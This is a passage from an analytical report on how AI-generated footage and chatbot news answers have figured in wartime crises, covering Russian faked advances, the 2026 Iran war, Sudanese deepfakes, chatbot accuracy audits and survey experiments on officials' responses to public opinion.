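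The military analyst Rob Lee said on 5 December that the Russian command had recently removed the commander of a regiment in the Dobropillia area. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) reported that the commander had presented AI-manipulated videos as evidence of advances that never happened. ISW said it was unclear whether the dismissal, if the report is true, was an isolated case or part of a wider effort to stop false reporting.

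If the accounts are right, the correction took weeks, although ordinary drone reconnaissance might have settled the question in a day. The officers at each level had a motive to accept good news. This problem differs from the shortage of time that presidents complained about. A false report of success removes the reason to stop and check, so the attack on the next village starts too soon.

It is hard to establish how much AI is to blame. Russian officers were exaggerating their gains long before they could generate video, and Russian bloggers call the results "pretty reports". The anonymous source described spoken boasts and did not mention videos. Footage probably makes it easier for a commander to convince a sceptical superior, and the removal of the regiment commander suggests that some tried this. But nobody has published an order that was based on a particular clip, and outsiders do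 not know whether Putin saw any of the clips.

The videos may also mislead people outside Russia. ISW thinks they are meant to make Ukraine's defence appear to be collapsing, which could discourage Ukraine's supporters. Its analysts also warned that AI-edited footage threatens open-source intelligence, the practice of establishing facts from public material such as videos and satellite images. People who rely on this analysis to follow the war now have to allow more time for it or accept more mistakes.

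### Genuine footage that people called fake

On 15 March 2026, the day he first complained about the burning carrier, Trump also said that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist and that the pictures of them were AI-generated. Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of explosive-laden Iranian boats apparently attacking two fuel tankers. The attack killed at least one crew member.

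Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026) records Trump's reasons in full. He said that if the boats existed, American forces would have hit them as they had hit others. He also dismissed a large rally in Tehran for Iran's new supreme leader, saying that anyone who knew the country knew 250,000 people would not turn out to praise him. Reuters and other organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran, but a brief search by Reuters found no Western report of the 250,000 figure.

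Both arguments start from the base rate, as Pakistan's defence minister should have done in 2016. This works badly when a leader is overconfident about the base rate. Suppose a leader gives the boats a 2% chance of existing and thinks a video of them is only twice as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. The video raises the estimate to 4%, and the leader may dismiss the next ten videos as the work of the same forger. Evidence that a forger could not easily supply, such as a damaged tanker and a dead sailor, should have moved the estimate.

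The denial had no visible effect on policy. On the same flight, Trump said he had asked about seven countries to help police the Strait of Hormuz and warned that a few people dropping mines could close it. The navy presumably relied on its own reports of boats. The transcript does not show whether Trump believed his denial or found it convenient, since all the images he rejected were unwelcome to him. The carrier episode may also have made him quicker to suspect that images were AI-generated, but the call is undated, so even the order of events is uncertain.

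On 28 February American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, causing the war's worst reported loss of civilian life. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some accounts belonging to government opponents abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the photograph was later verified as authentic. They note that many people were inclined to doubt it because the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

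The people who disputed the photograph had no power over the American response. Two weeks after the strike, Trump told reporters that it was under investigation, and he did not call the evidence fake. The American military could examine its own targeting records, so doubts about the photograph could not mislead the Pentagon. Those doubts could have reduced the pressure on the Pentagon to finish the investigation quickly and publish the result, though no one has measured whether they did.

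Doubt may have put people in danger during the war of June 2025 by delaying their evacuation. Alimardani and Rigot describe Iranians who had heard so many official lies that they assumed the government was inventing the death toll. Many also distrusted the evacuation warnings that Israel issued for parts of Tehran, and AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated beside the real ones. AI was only one cause of the confusion. Some genuine warnings described the areas vaguely or wrongly, and some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout.

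*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compares reactions to two recordings that circulated during Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked conversation, in which he and others disparaged the 2018 revolution, was an AI fabrication. Investigations found it authentic, so reactions to it help show whether the public accepts a false claim of fakery. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording of what he said was the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordering an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated.

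Mohamed classified about a hundred of the most-liked replies to each post. Of those responding to Ardol, 91.4% distrusted his statement and only 1.9% accepted that AI had made the recording, so his attempt to claim the liar's dividend failed. Many argued that no AI of the time could have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Of those responding to Gould, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. The fake therefore deceived a larger share of respondents than the false denial did, though still a small minority.

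Only about a tenth of the reasons that Mohamed recorded for distrusting Gould's post had to do with AI, while more than a third concerned Gould himself or his supposed motives. Some commenters accepted the recording and defended what the general seemed to be saying. Those who rejected it because they supported the army or disliked the person who posted it were right, but the same habits would lead them to reject a genuine recording. The most-liked replies under two posts are also a poor sample of Sudanese opinion. Today's AI could imitate slang and overlapping voices far better than the tools of 2023.

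Some Sudanese also treated footage of Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, as AI-generated amid rumours that he had died. Whether an enemy commander is alive can matter a great deal in a crisis because it determines whom to negotiate with. On 16 March 2026 Trump said he did not know whether Iran's new supreme leader was dead. A video of him would now be weaker evidence that he was alive than it once would have been.

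### Which routes the footage took

The table compares the cases by the route by which footage can influence a decision. Several cases involved more than one route, so it lists the one with the best evidence.

| Case | Route | Time to a public correction | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky surrender video, 2022 | Subordinates | Same day | No known surrender |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Markets | Same morning | Brief fall in share prices |
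| Fake nuclear alert, India and Pakistan, 2025 | Adversary | Unknown | Fighting stopped the same day |
| Burning carrier, 2026 | Leader | About one day | One telephone call |
| Kharg Island videos, 2026 | Adversary | Several hours | Iranian mockery |
| Russian claims of captured towns, 2026 | Subordinates | Days in public, apparently weeks inside the army | Reports of misguided orders; a commander reportedly removed |
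| Iranian boats, genuine, 2026 | Leader | None needed | Presidential denial, no visible change of policy |

Corrections reached the public quickly when the alleged victim could issue them. Zelensky, the Arlington fire department, Central Command and the Iranian oil company all knew the truth immediately and had good reason to announce it. Correction was slower in the Russian case, where the people on the ground who knew the truth had a reason to hide it from their superiors.

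The public route looks weaker than theory predicts. Millions of people saw the claim that Iran had sunk an American carrier, yet there are no reports of a public demand for retaliation that continued after the denial. This may not apply in peacetime, because the American public already knew that its forces were bombing Iran. Also, none of these fakes showed an atrocity against the viewer's own side that the government could not quickly disprove, which is the kind most likely to start such a demand.

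Most of the footage showed one side succeeding. Accounts sympathetic to Iran showed an Iranian victory at sea, Trump showed an American one, and Russian units showed their own flags over Ukrainian towns. None of the recorded cases was a provocation forged by a third party, the kind of fake that worried Chesney and Citron. Fake victories are safer than forged provocations because the supposed loser can check whether they happened. They may even reduce tension, as false claims perhaps did between India and Pakistan in 2019. They are dangerous mainly to a side that believes its own fakes, as the Russian army seems to have done.

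Trump's video of Kharg is unusual because he posted it himself, so no forger had to imitate him. Each fake he posts makes his next threat easier to ignore. That could be useful if the threat is a bluff, but if it isn't, the adversary loses time it might have used to back down.

Chatbots and automatic summaries also got many facts about these wars wrong. Their errors could have entered any of the routes, but no one has traced a leader's decision in these cases to an AI-written answer.

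### Has a synthetic clip led to the use of force?

No one has traced a decision to use force to a synthetic clip in any of these cases. The Russian orders come closest. If the Financial Times's source is right, commanders sent troops to attack from positions the army had never held or no longer held, and some of the false reports of capture came with AI-altered video. Soldiers may well have died as a result. But Russia had already decided to fight, the evidence for the orders is one anonymous account, and the video at most supported false reports that officers would have made anyway.

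The other possible cases of a video prompting an attack do not hold up. India struck Nur Khan before the fakes appeared, and Iran had already fired at the bases in Jordan when Trump posted his video. Only the timing of the drone attack on Al Minhad is uncertain, and Iran said that attack was a response to real deaths. That may not have been the true reason, but Iranian commanders had just lost men on Larak, so it would take positive evidence to show that they were reacting to a video of somewhere else.

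Synthetic footage has had smaller effects on behaviour. Traders briefly sold shares, a president telephoned a general, and Iranian civilians had to decide whether to trust a warning. In each case, people had little time to decide, which fits the general argument. People who could order an attack usually had a better source than the clip and, as far as the record shows, used it.

There is also no documented case of a government holding back its forces because it mistook genuine footage for a fake. The evidence for harmful delay comes from civilians in Tehran, who lacked the sources that governments have. The closest official case is Trump's refusal to believe the boats were real, but he was asking allies for warships at the time.

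### Cases that stay hidden

The published record leaves out much of what matters here, and the omissions do not all push the conclusion the same way.

Crude fakes are easier to identify than good ones. ISW could count the Russian videos in which a soldier vanished or a flag jumped to the other side of its pole, but a clip without such errors would look like ordinary evidence of a Russian advance. If a flawless fake had ever led a government to strike, the public might still believe the event it showed was real. Well-made fakes cause too little alarm because they do not appear in lists of fakes.

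Governments also keep their near misses secret. The Lincoln call became public because Trump mentioned it, unprompted, at a meeting about renovating a concert hall. Other leaders may have made the same kind of call many times without disclosing it. Some of those calls may have gone less smoothly, with a general who could not be reached or a staff that took three hours to respond. Others will have been so routine that nobody remembers them. Hidden near misses could therefore be evidence of danger or of a system that works, and outsiders cannot tell which because they don't see them.

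A fake that contributed to a major attack would be harder to hide for long. Journalists, opposition politicians and eventually historians examine the reasons for wars closely, and the deceived government would have a motive to blame the forger. The lack of any known case after almost five years is therefore some evidence that none has occurred. That evidence is weaker for small strikes, which get little scrutiny, and for secretive states, whose records may never open.

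Even a record with no escalations would rule out little. Suppose, to use invented figures, that twenty crises since 2022 had each included a convincing fake and that none of the fakes had led to the use of force. The chance of a convincing fake leading to force in a given crisis could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate twenty crises in a row would produce no such case about one time in twenty. If only half of such failures became public, the limit would rise to 28%. Most of the recorded fakes did not convince any decision-maker, so the number of real tests is probably well below twenty.

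The recorded cases also lag behind the tools. The Zelensky video was poor even by the standards of 2022, and the first Lincoln clip showed aircraft of the wrong shape floating beside it. The generators available at the end of 2026 make fewer such mistakes. Leaders have so far been able to rely on a better source than the footage. Improvements in video do not remove that source, but they make the footage more likely to still look genuine while a leader waits for an answer.

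## AI-written answers and summaries as a source of war news

A president can ask a general whether a ship is burning, but other people have to rely on the news, and some now get it from chatbots. About 7% of people, and up to 15% of those under 25, use AI assistants for news every week, according to a survey cited in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. On X, anyone can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post to ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

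AI-written answers can add to the public pressure on a leader when they are wrong and relieve it when they are right. Officials also use language models to summarise documents, so an error could reach a leader through the leader's own staff.

### From several reports to one answer

When someone asks a chatbot about breaking news, the software turns the question into search queries, retrieves some web pages and writes an answer from them. Suppose someone asks whether a missile has hit a warship, and the claim first appeared half an hour ago. The search might find an anonymous post, two websites that copied it and a news agency's report that the navy has not commented. Anyone who read all four pages would see that the claim has one weak source, but an answer that begins "Multiple reports indicate that a missile struck the ship" would hide this.

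*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined Grok's answers to fact-checking requests from January and February 2026. It found that 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Analysts judge a report partly by its source, which most of these answers did not identify.

Other chatbots have similar problems. For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers. They found that 45% had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, largely because of Gemini, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they may lose audiences to chatbots. They also told the chatbots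 to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

A summary can also change the meaning of a report. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Apple's new feature for summarising phone notifications shortened a New York Times alert about the warrant to "Netanyahu arrested". The next month it turned a BBC alert into a false report that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the murder of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Both errors appeared under the news organisation's name, so readers had little reason to suspect that software had written them. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

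### Corrections and outdated pages

The original report usually stays online after a correction, so a chatbot may retrieve both the report and the correction. In late May 2025, the EBU's journalists asked Copilot who the Pope was. It answered that he was Francis and added that Francis had died on 21 April.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such errors in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They tested 13 language models on questions whose answers change over time, and the best, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly with web search. They then retested the two leading models on the questions each had got wrong, giving them only the pages that contained the right answer. If a model now succeeded, they put the other pages back. The most common problem was distraction, where a model answered correctly from the right pages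 alone but failed again when it also had the others. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, so everyday accuracy is probably higher than 70%.

A chatbot can't solve this by relying on the newest page. Hu and colleagues also tested models on pages where an unreliable site had republished an outdated claim under a later date. Similarly, in March 2026, Iran's claim to have "neutralized" the Abraham Lincoln came two weeks after the American denial, so a chatbot that used the latest report would have given the false account.

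Some chatbot errors persist even after a fact-checker has published the correct answer. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about the claims it was checking, once just before it published each article and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Grok, for instance, kept describing a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. In several other cases the chatbots' answers were corrected after publication, often with a citation to Full Fact's article.

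### The first hour

In the first hour of a crisis, usually no correction has been published yet. The EBU study found that chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories and complicated sequences of events. Excluding sourcing issues, 46% of answers about why the United States had bombed Yemen had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

More recent systems do much better when a reliable report exists. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages from 9 to 22 February 2026, just before the Iran war. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13%. The BBC's articles are also easy to find online, which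 favours the chatbots.

Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the errors to retrieval, and found that chatbots almost always answered correctly once they had the right source. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, but Suzgun's team asked about details in a single article, while the questions in Hu's tests often brought up pages that disagreed. A crisis is likely to cause both problems. At first there is no reliable page to retrieve, and a few hours later there is one, but also many earlier pages that contradict it.

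People in a crisis also ask questions that assume something false, such as why Iran sank the Lincoln. When Suzgun and colleagues included false details in their questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Real fighting can make a chatbot more likely to label a fake video as real. In June 2025 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, collected nearly 130,000 posts by Grok about the first days of the Israel-Iran war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, that was viewed 6.8 million times. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first 31% of the replies confirmed the damage, and Grok sometimes gave opposite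 answers within the same minute. In another case, Grok judged a fake video of collapsing buildings to be real after drawing on accurate news reports of Iranian strikes, which made an attack more likely but did not show whether the clip was genuine.

A confirmation from Grok was therefore weak evidence that the video was real. Suppose Grok would have confirmed a genuine airport video 80% of the time, an invented figure. A confirmation would then be about 2.6 times as likely for a real video as for the fake one. Someone who gave the video an even chance of being real should have been only 72% sure after Grok confirmed it.

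Chatbots can also dismiss real attacks. On the first day of the 2026 war, when users asked Grok about footage of the strike on the school in Minab, it attributed the footage to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* by Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Factnameh also found that Grok's answer could depend on the language of the question. When asked in English about a fake video of falling missiles, Grok described real Iranian strikes on Israel, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza.

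The best answer in the first hour is often that nobody knows yet. Grok gave that answer consistently in one case in June 2025, when users asked about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. It replied more than 170 times that it could not verify the claim.

Chatbots now decline to answer much less often, however. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that leading chatbots repeated false news claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. According to the EBU study, the share of NewsGuard's questions that chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% to zero over the same period. In 2024 the chatbots gave false answers to about 26% of the questions they did answer, so nearly half of the increase could have come from answering every question. NewsGuard's *Quarterly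 AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at a little over 28% in January 2026, though that audit used only ten false claims.

### Why the 2026 audits disagree

Chatbots did much better in a July 2026 test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard than in Full Fact's. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the falsehood.

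AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. This difference matters because people see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

Full Fact reported errors without saying how many answers it had checked, so its results cannot give a success rate. It also tested the models through interfaces meant for software developers. OpenAI objected that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience, and that links to social media posts were a poor substitute for the images themselves. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

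Timing probably explains part of the difference too. Full Fact first asked its questions just before it published a correction, while NewsGuard had already fact-checked the stories that NPR used. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a co-author of *Fact-check?*, which found that AI tools give more false answers when there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. The NPR test is therefore a better guide to how a chatbot will describe an attack a week after it happens than an hour after.

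### When a quick answer helps

Grok also spread accurate checks during the Iran war. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the organisation behind the fact-checking service Factnameh, counted Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh. There were three on 27 February, 147 the next day, when the war began, and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh had started tracing the Minab footage within hours of the strike, so Grok could pass its findings to people who did not read Persian. The count leaves out replies that did not mention Factnameh, so it does not show how often Grok was right.

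The main attraction of such checks is speed. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges between users and Grok from March to May 2025 and found a median reply time of 2.68 minutes. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. Among posts that users had asked Grok about, the first note rated helpful took a median of 21 hours to appear.

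Grok can check a post instantly, but users typically asked it to do so about six hours after the post went up, and its median reply of any kind got 44 views. A Community Note appears later than a Grok reply, but everyone who sees the post can read it. In most cases, an instant check probably exposes a fake sooner only for the person who asks.

Grok also needed help from people. Its answers about the fake airport improved after a Community Note appeared under the video, and it cited the note 67 times. But AI accounts write 5% to 10% of the notes the public sees each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. If a chatbot cites a note that another AI wrote from the same early reports, the note may not be an independent check.

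A chatbot can also reassure people who wrongly doubt something true. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Another AI system agreed with 84.2% of a sample of the "true" verdicts. Community Notes can't do this, because X does not display notes that confirm a post. Chatbots may therefore be useful against the liar's dividend, although only about 5% of the requests concerned the authenticity of an image or video.

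Longer conversations with a chatbot can change beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This seriously limits the method in the first hour of a crisis, when there may be no counterevidence yet.

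Rani and colleagues then tested whether people also learn to judge news for themselves. Over a month, 67 participants rated pairs of headlines and images as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and then rated new pairs alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. When participants rated new pairs alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The researchers had removed the items that their chatbot got wrong, so participants never had to catch its mistakes. The study was small, but it does not support the hope that chatbots will better prepare people for a crisis in which the chatbot fails.

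### Officials' summaries and briefings

Summarising is the best-documented official use of generative AI. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions. Unlike most of Grok's replies, the annotated summaries let an analyst trace a claim to its source.

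There is less evidence about military decisions. Palantir, an American software company, advertises a platform that uses language models and data from many sources to help commanders understand a battlefield. The Chinese military has developed a decision-support system called StarSee. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators that better data integration and decision-support tools were important for modernising nuclear command. These examples show that armed forces want such tools, but not that a leader has used force because of a language model's summary.

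AI tools may also have prevented mistakes. Press reports say analytic software helped clarify what was happening at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. The reports don't establish that the software was generative AI.

Repeated summarising could remove warnings from a briefing, though this is conjecture. Suppose an embassy summarises local reports, a regional desk summarises the embassy's cable, and an AI assistant summarises the desk's note for the president. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the word "unconfirmed", the word will be missing from the president's version about one time in four. Human summarisers also drop caveats, but they can remember their doubts when someone asks.

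Some scholars of nuclear strategy worry about software that generates detailed scenarios of what an adversary may do next. They argue that vivid stories of escalation could make nuclear war seem more thinkable and lead officials to see hostile intent in ambiguous moves. A government might then take precautions that alarm the other side, and that alarm would seem to confirm the scenario.

A generated scenario is not evidence that an attack is coming, so it should not change a leader's estimate of the risk unless it includes something the staff had missed. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can picture it easily, and under time pressure they often defer to automated advice. These findings make it plausible that generated scenarios could sway leaders, but the argument relies on invented crises rather than real ones. Planners have also written alarming scenarios by hand for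 decades. Software would produce more of them, make them more polished, and perhaps make them look more objective.

Holmes and Wheeler, who study nuclear crises, are more hopeful. They think detached analysis could help leaders understand an adversary's point of view and find ways to show restraint. The effect may well depend on what the staff ask for. If they request only attack scenarios, they will get nothing else. Also requesting innocent explanations for the same troop movements might slow a leader down.

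### What nobody has measured

No published audit measures how AI-written answers or summaries change the time a leader takes to decide. The audits score answers to questions the public might ask. The only times Bobek and colleagues measured were how quickly Grok replied and how long people waited before asking.

Whether AI summaries give leaders more time to decide depends on how long errors take to discover as well as how often they occur. In a hypothetical example, a staff needs 30 minutes to read the incoming reports, and an AI summary reduces this to five. If one summary in ten contains an error that takes three hours to discover, the tool still saves seven minutes on average. But when a summary does contain an error, the leader loses more than two and a half hours or decides before anyone finds it.

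To replace these figures with real ones, researchers would need the dated records of decisions that they lacked for television, and records of when officials consulted an AI tool. Governments could collect both in their own exercises without waiting for a crisis.

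## Experiments and exercises with publics, officials and planners

Experiments can show what a leader would have done if a clip had never appeared, which records of real crises can't. Researchers give similar people two versions of the same event that differ in one detail, then compare their answers. Experiments are less realistic than actual crises because participants know the event is invented.

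A fabricated clip can push a government toward force through public anger only if it changes what viewers want, and officials then learn what viewers want and let it alter their advice. A clip can also persuade an official directly. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but usually one at a time, on different people and for different reasons.

### Video against text

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign policy scenario in a survey: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone and a short text. The video's effects were about the same as those of the long text alone and slightly weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions had more effect than the short text on every measure except attentiveness. The researchers, who preregistered the study, had expected the video to arouse the strongest emotions and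 shift policy preferences the most. That expectation matches an assumption in *Retweets to Midnight* and much of the writing on deepfakes that people react more strongly to pictures than to words.

The researchers wanted to know whether scholars of international relations should use AI video in their surveys, so they did not test whether viewers would mistake a fake for real footage. The result suggests that the amount of detail people get about an event matters more than whether it comes as video or text. On social media, though, the alternative to a fake video is often a single false sentence, which is closer to the study's short text. A forged clip may therefore affect people more than a one-line rumour, and about as much as a full false article, which a language model can write almost for free.

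The researchers did not detect a difference between video and long text, but that does not show there is none. Survey participants also have to get through the material they are given, while someone scrolling on a phone will watch a 15-second clip and skip a page of text. Video's main advantage may therefore be that people see it at all, and an experiment that shows everyone the material removes that advantage.

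### Belief in a hurry

In a 2020 experiment, the psychologists Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested how time pressure affects belief in news headlines. Participants judged each headline within seconds while holding a pattern in memory, then judged it again with no time limit and nothing to remember. The second time, they believed fewer of the false headlines and believed the true ones about as much as before.

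This result is encouraging for anyone who wants leaders to wait, but a headline contains a claim that a reader can think about, while a good AI video may contain no visible clue. Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study recognised about half of the fakes they saw, and looking at the clips for longer might not have helped. Extra time probably helps when viewers use it to think about something other than the picture, such as whether a navy could lose an aircraft carrier without anyone else noticing. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the headline experiment with AI-generated footage of an attack.

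### Denying real evidence

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the opposite mistake, dismissing something true. In five survey experiments, published in the American Political Science Review in 2025, they told more than 15,000 American adults about real scandals involving politicians and then showed them invented responses from those politicians. Some cast doubt on whether the story was true, and others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, even among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

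The denials worked when participants had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had seen it on video. If the same holds in wartime, a government that has shelled a town will find it easier to dismiss a written report than footage, and the liar's dividend will be smaller for the evidence that matters most in a crisis. The Sudanese who rejected Mubarak Ardol's claim that AI had fabricated a leaked recording reacted in the same way.

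But participants may have trusted video because convincing fakes were still rare when the experiments ran, and finding out whether people still do would require repeating them. The experiments also did not include officials. Voters judging a politician have a party to defend, whereas an official deciding whether to condemn an ally over a video has different loyalties and better sources.

### What advisers do with an opinion poll

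If a clip enrages the public, its effect depends on the people who advise the leader. Between October 2024 and January 2025, researchers tested how such people respond to public opinion. The participants were 103 sitting British MPs and 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Each played the national security adviser to the president or the prime minister and read invented intelligence memos about three crises.

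In one scenario, Iran fired missiles with nerve agents at American or British bases, although the leader of the country attacked had publicly threatened a devastating nuclear response. The attack killed about 4,700 of that country's troops and 6,100 civilians. The adviser could recommend a limited nuclear strike, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause heavy collateral damage, or a large conventional strike, which had a moderate chance and would cause less damage. According to the memo, the government was divided. Some participants then learned that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups.

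In another crisis scenario, Pakistan dropped four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, and participants estimated whether India's prime minister would want to reply with nuclear weapons. This time the poll was of Indians, with 82% either for or against nuclear use, depending on the version. The table gives the share of participants who thought each outcome likely, first when the public opposed nuclear use and then when it was in favour.

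| Question | American employees | British employees | British MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you advise a nuclear strike on Iran? | 34% → 57% | 26% → 42% | 19% → 35% |
| Would your leader prefer one? | 48% → 67% | 37% → 59% | 23% → 36% |
| Would India's leader prefer a nuclear reply to Pakistan? | 61% → 82% | 58% → 83% | 64% → 77% |

The differences among government employees were far too large to be due to chance. The MPs' results on Iran are less certain because so few MPs took part. Their 16-point shift on the advice narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their shift on what the prime minister would prefer fell well short of it.

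In the third crisis, North Korea fired two nuclear missiles at an American or British carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 42,000 people. A favourable poll raised the share advising a nuclear reply by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Participants were more willing to recommend nuclear weapons in this crisis, whatever the public thought. Perhaps they saw retaliation in kind as a strategic matter in which voters had little say. A sample of 103 MPs could easily miss an effect of this size, so the null results don't show that MPs ignore the public.

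This pattern fits Robinson's model of news coverage quite well, since he expected outside pressure to matter when a government was undecided. The memo about Iran told participants that their government was split, so the experiment measured the influence of public opinion under conditions that favoured it. Similar experiments suggest that officials who take part in surveys respond to polls. Public support raised willingness to use force by 16 points among members of Israel's parliament, 15 among American military officers and 19 among British MPs, who were asked about naval patrols in the South China Sea.

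But the polls in the experiment were very lopsided. Moving from 81% against to 81% in favour, a swing of 62 points, raised the share of Americans advising a nuclear strike by 23 points. If the effect is proportional, a clip that shifted opinion by five points would shift the advice by about two. To matter much by shifting public opinion, a clip would need to change many minds or arrive when advisers were almost evenly split.

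Officials in a real crisis would not have a poll about an event that happened an hour ago. The polls in the Iran memo predated the attack. An adviser would have to use angry posts, calls from members of parliament and journalists' questions to guess what the public wanted. Angry people post more than calm ones, so the adviser could easily overestimate the public's anger. Nobody has tested whether advisers give a burst of online anger as much weight as a poll.

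The answers about India matter for the adversary route. Participants thought a foreign leader was more likely to use nuclear weapons when his public favoured it, and this included participants whose own advice on North Korea had barely changed in response to the polls. A forger could exploit this by faking public support for a strike, even if no voters were fooled. Fake footage of crowds in Delhi demanding a nuclear strike might alarm officials in Islamabad, who can't judge Indian opinion as easily as Indian officials can. India is a democracy, though, and participants might have given less weight to crowds in Pyongyang.

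### Threats a president can walk back

Advisers may also worry about audience costs, which another experiment tested on 1,001 American adults. They read about a fictional President Smith, who announced on Twitter that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. Some participants read only that announcement. Others read a version in which Smith added that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. In a third version, Smith promised to strike back with nuclear weapons.

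Two days later in the story, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith then ordered either a nuclear or a conventional strike, and participants said whether they approved of how the president had handled the crisis.

President Smith was no less popular after making the vague threat and then using only conventional weapons than after making no threat. Using only conventional weapons after the explicit nuclear threat significantly lowered Smith's approval. Participants also approved less when Smith followed the vague threat with a nuclear strike than when he didn't, and neither threat increased their own support for using nuclear weapons. Participants had understood the vague post as a nuclear threat, since 151 people in a follow-up thought nuclear use was about as likely after it as after the explicit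 one.

A president who reacts to a clip with a vague threat can therefore probably back down easily, while a specific promise is harder to abandon. This is reassuring about most of what leaders post in anger, but less so when a president names the weapon or the target.

The experiment covers only part of the problem a fake would create. In its story, the attack on Okinawa was real, and Smith always responded with some kind of military force. No participant judged a president who had threatened a country over fake footage of a burning ship and then had to do nothing and explain why. The researchers also point out that leaders may believe vague threats trap them, whatever voters think. A leader who believed this would act as if it were true.

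### Doubtful attackers and smaller replies

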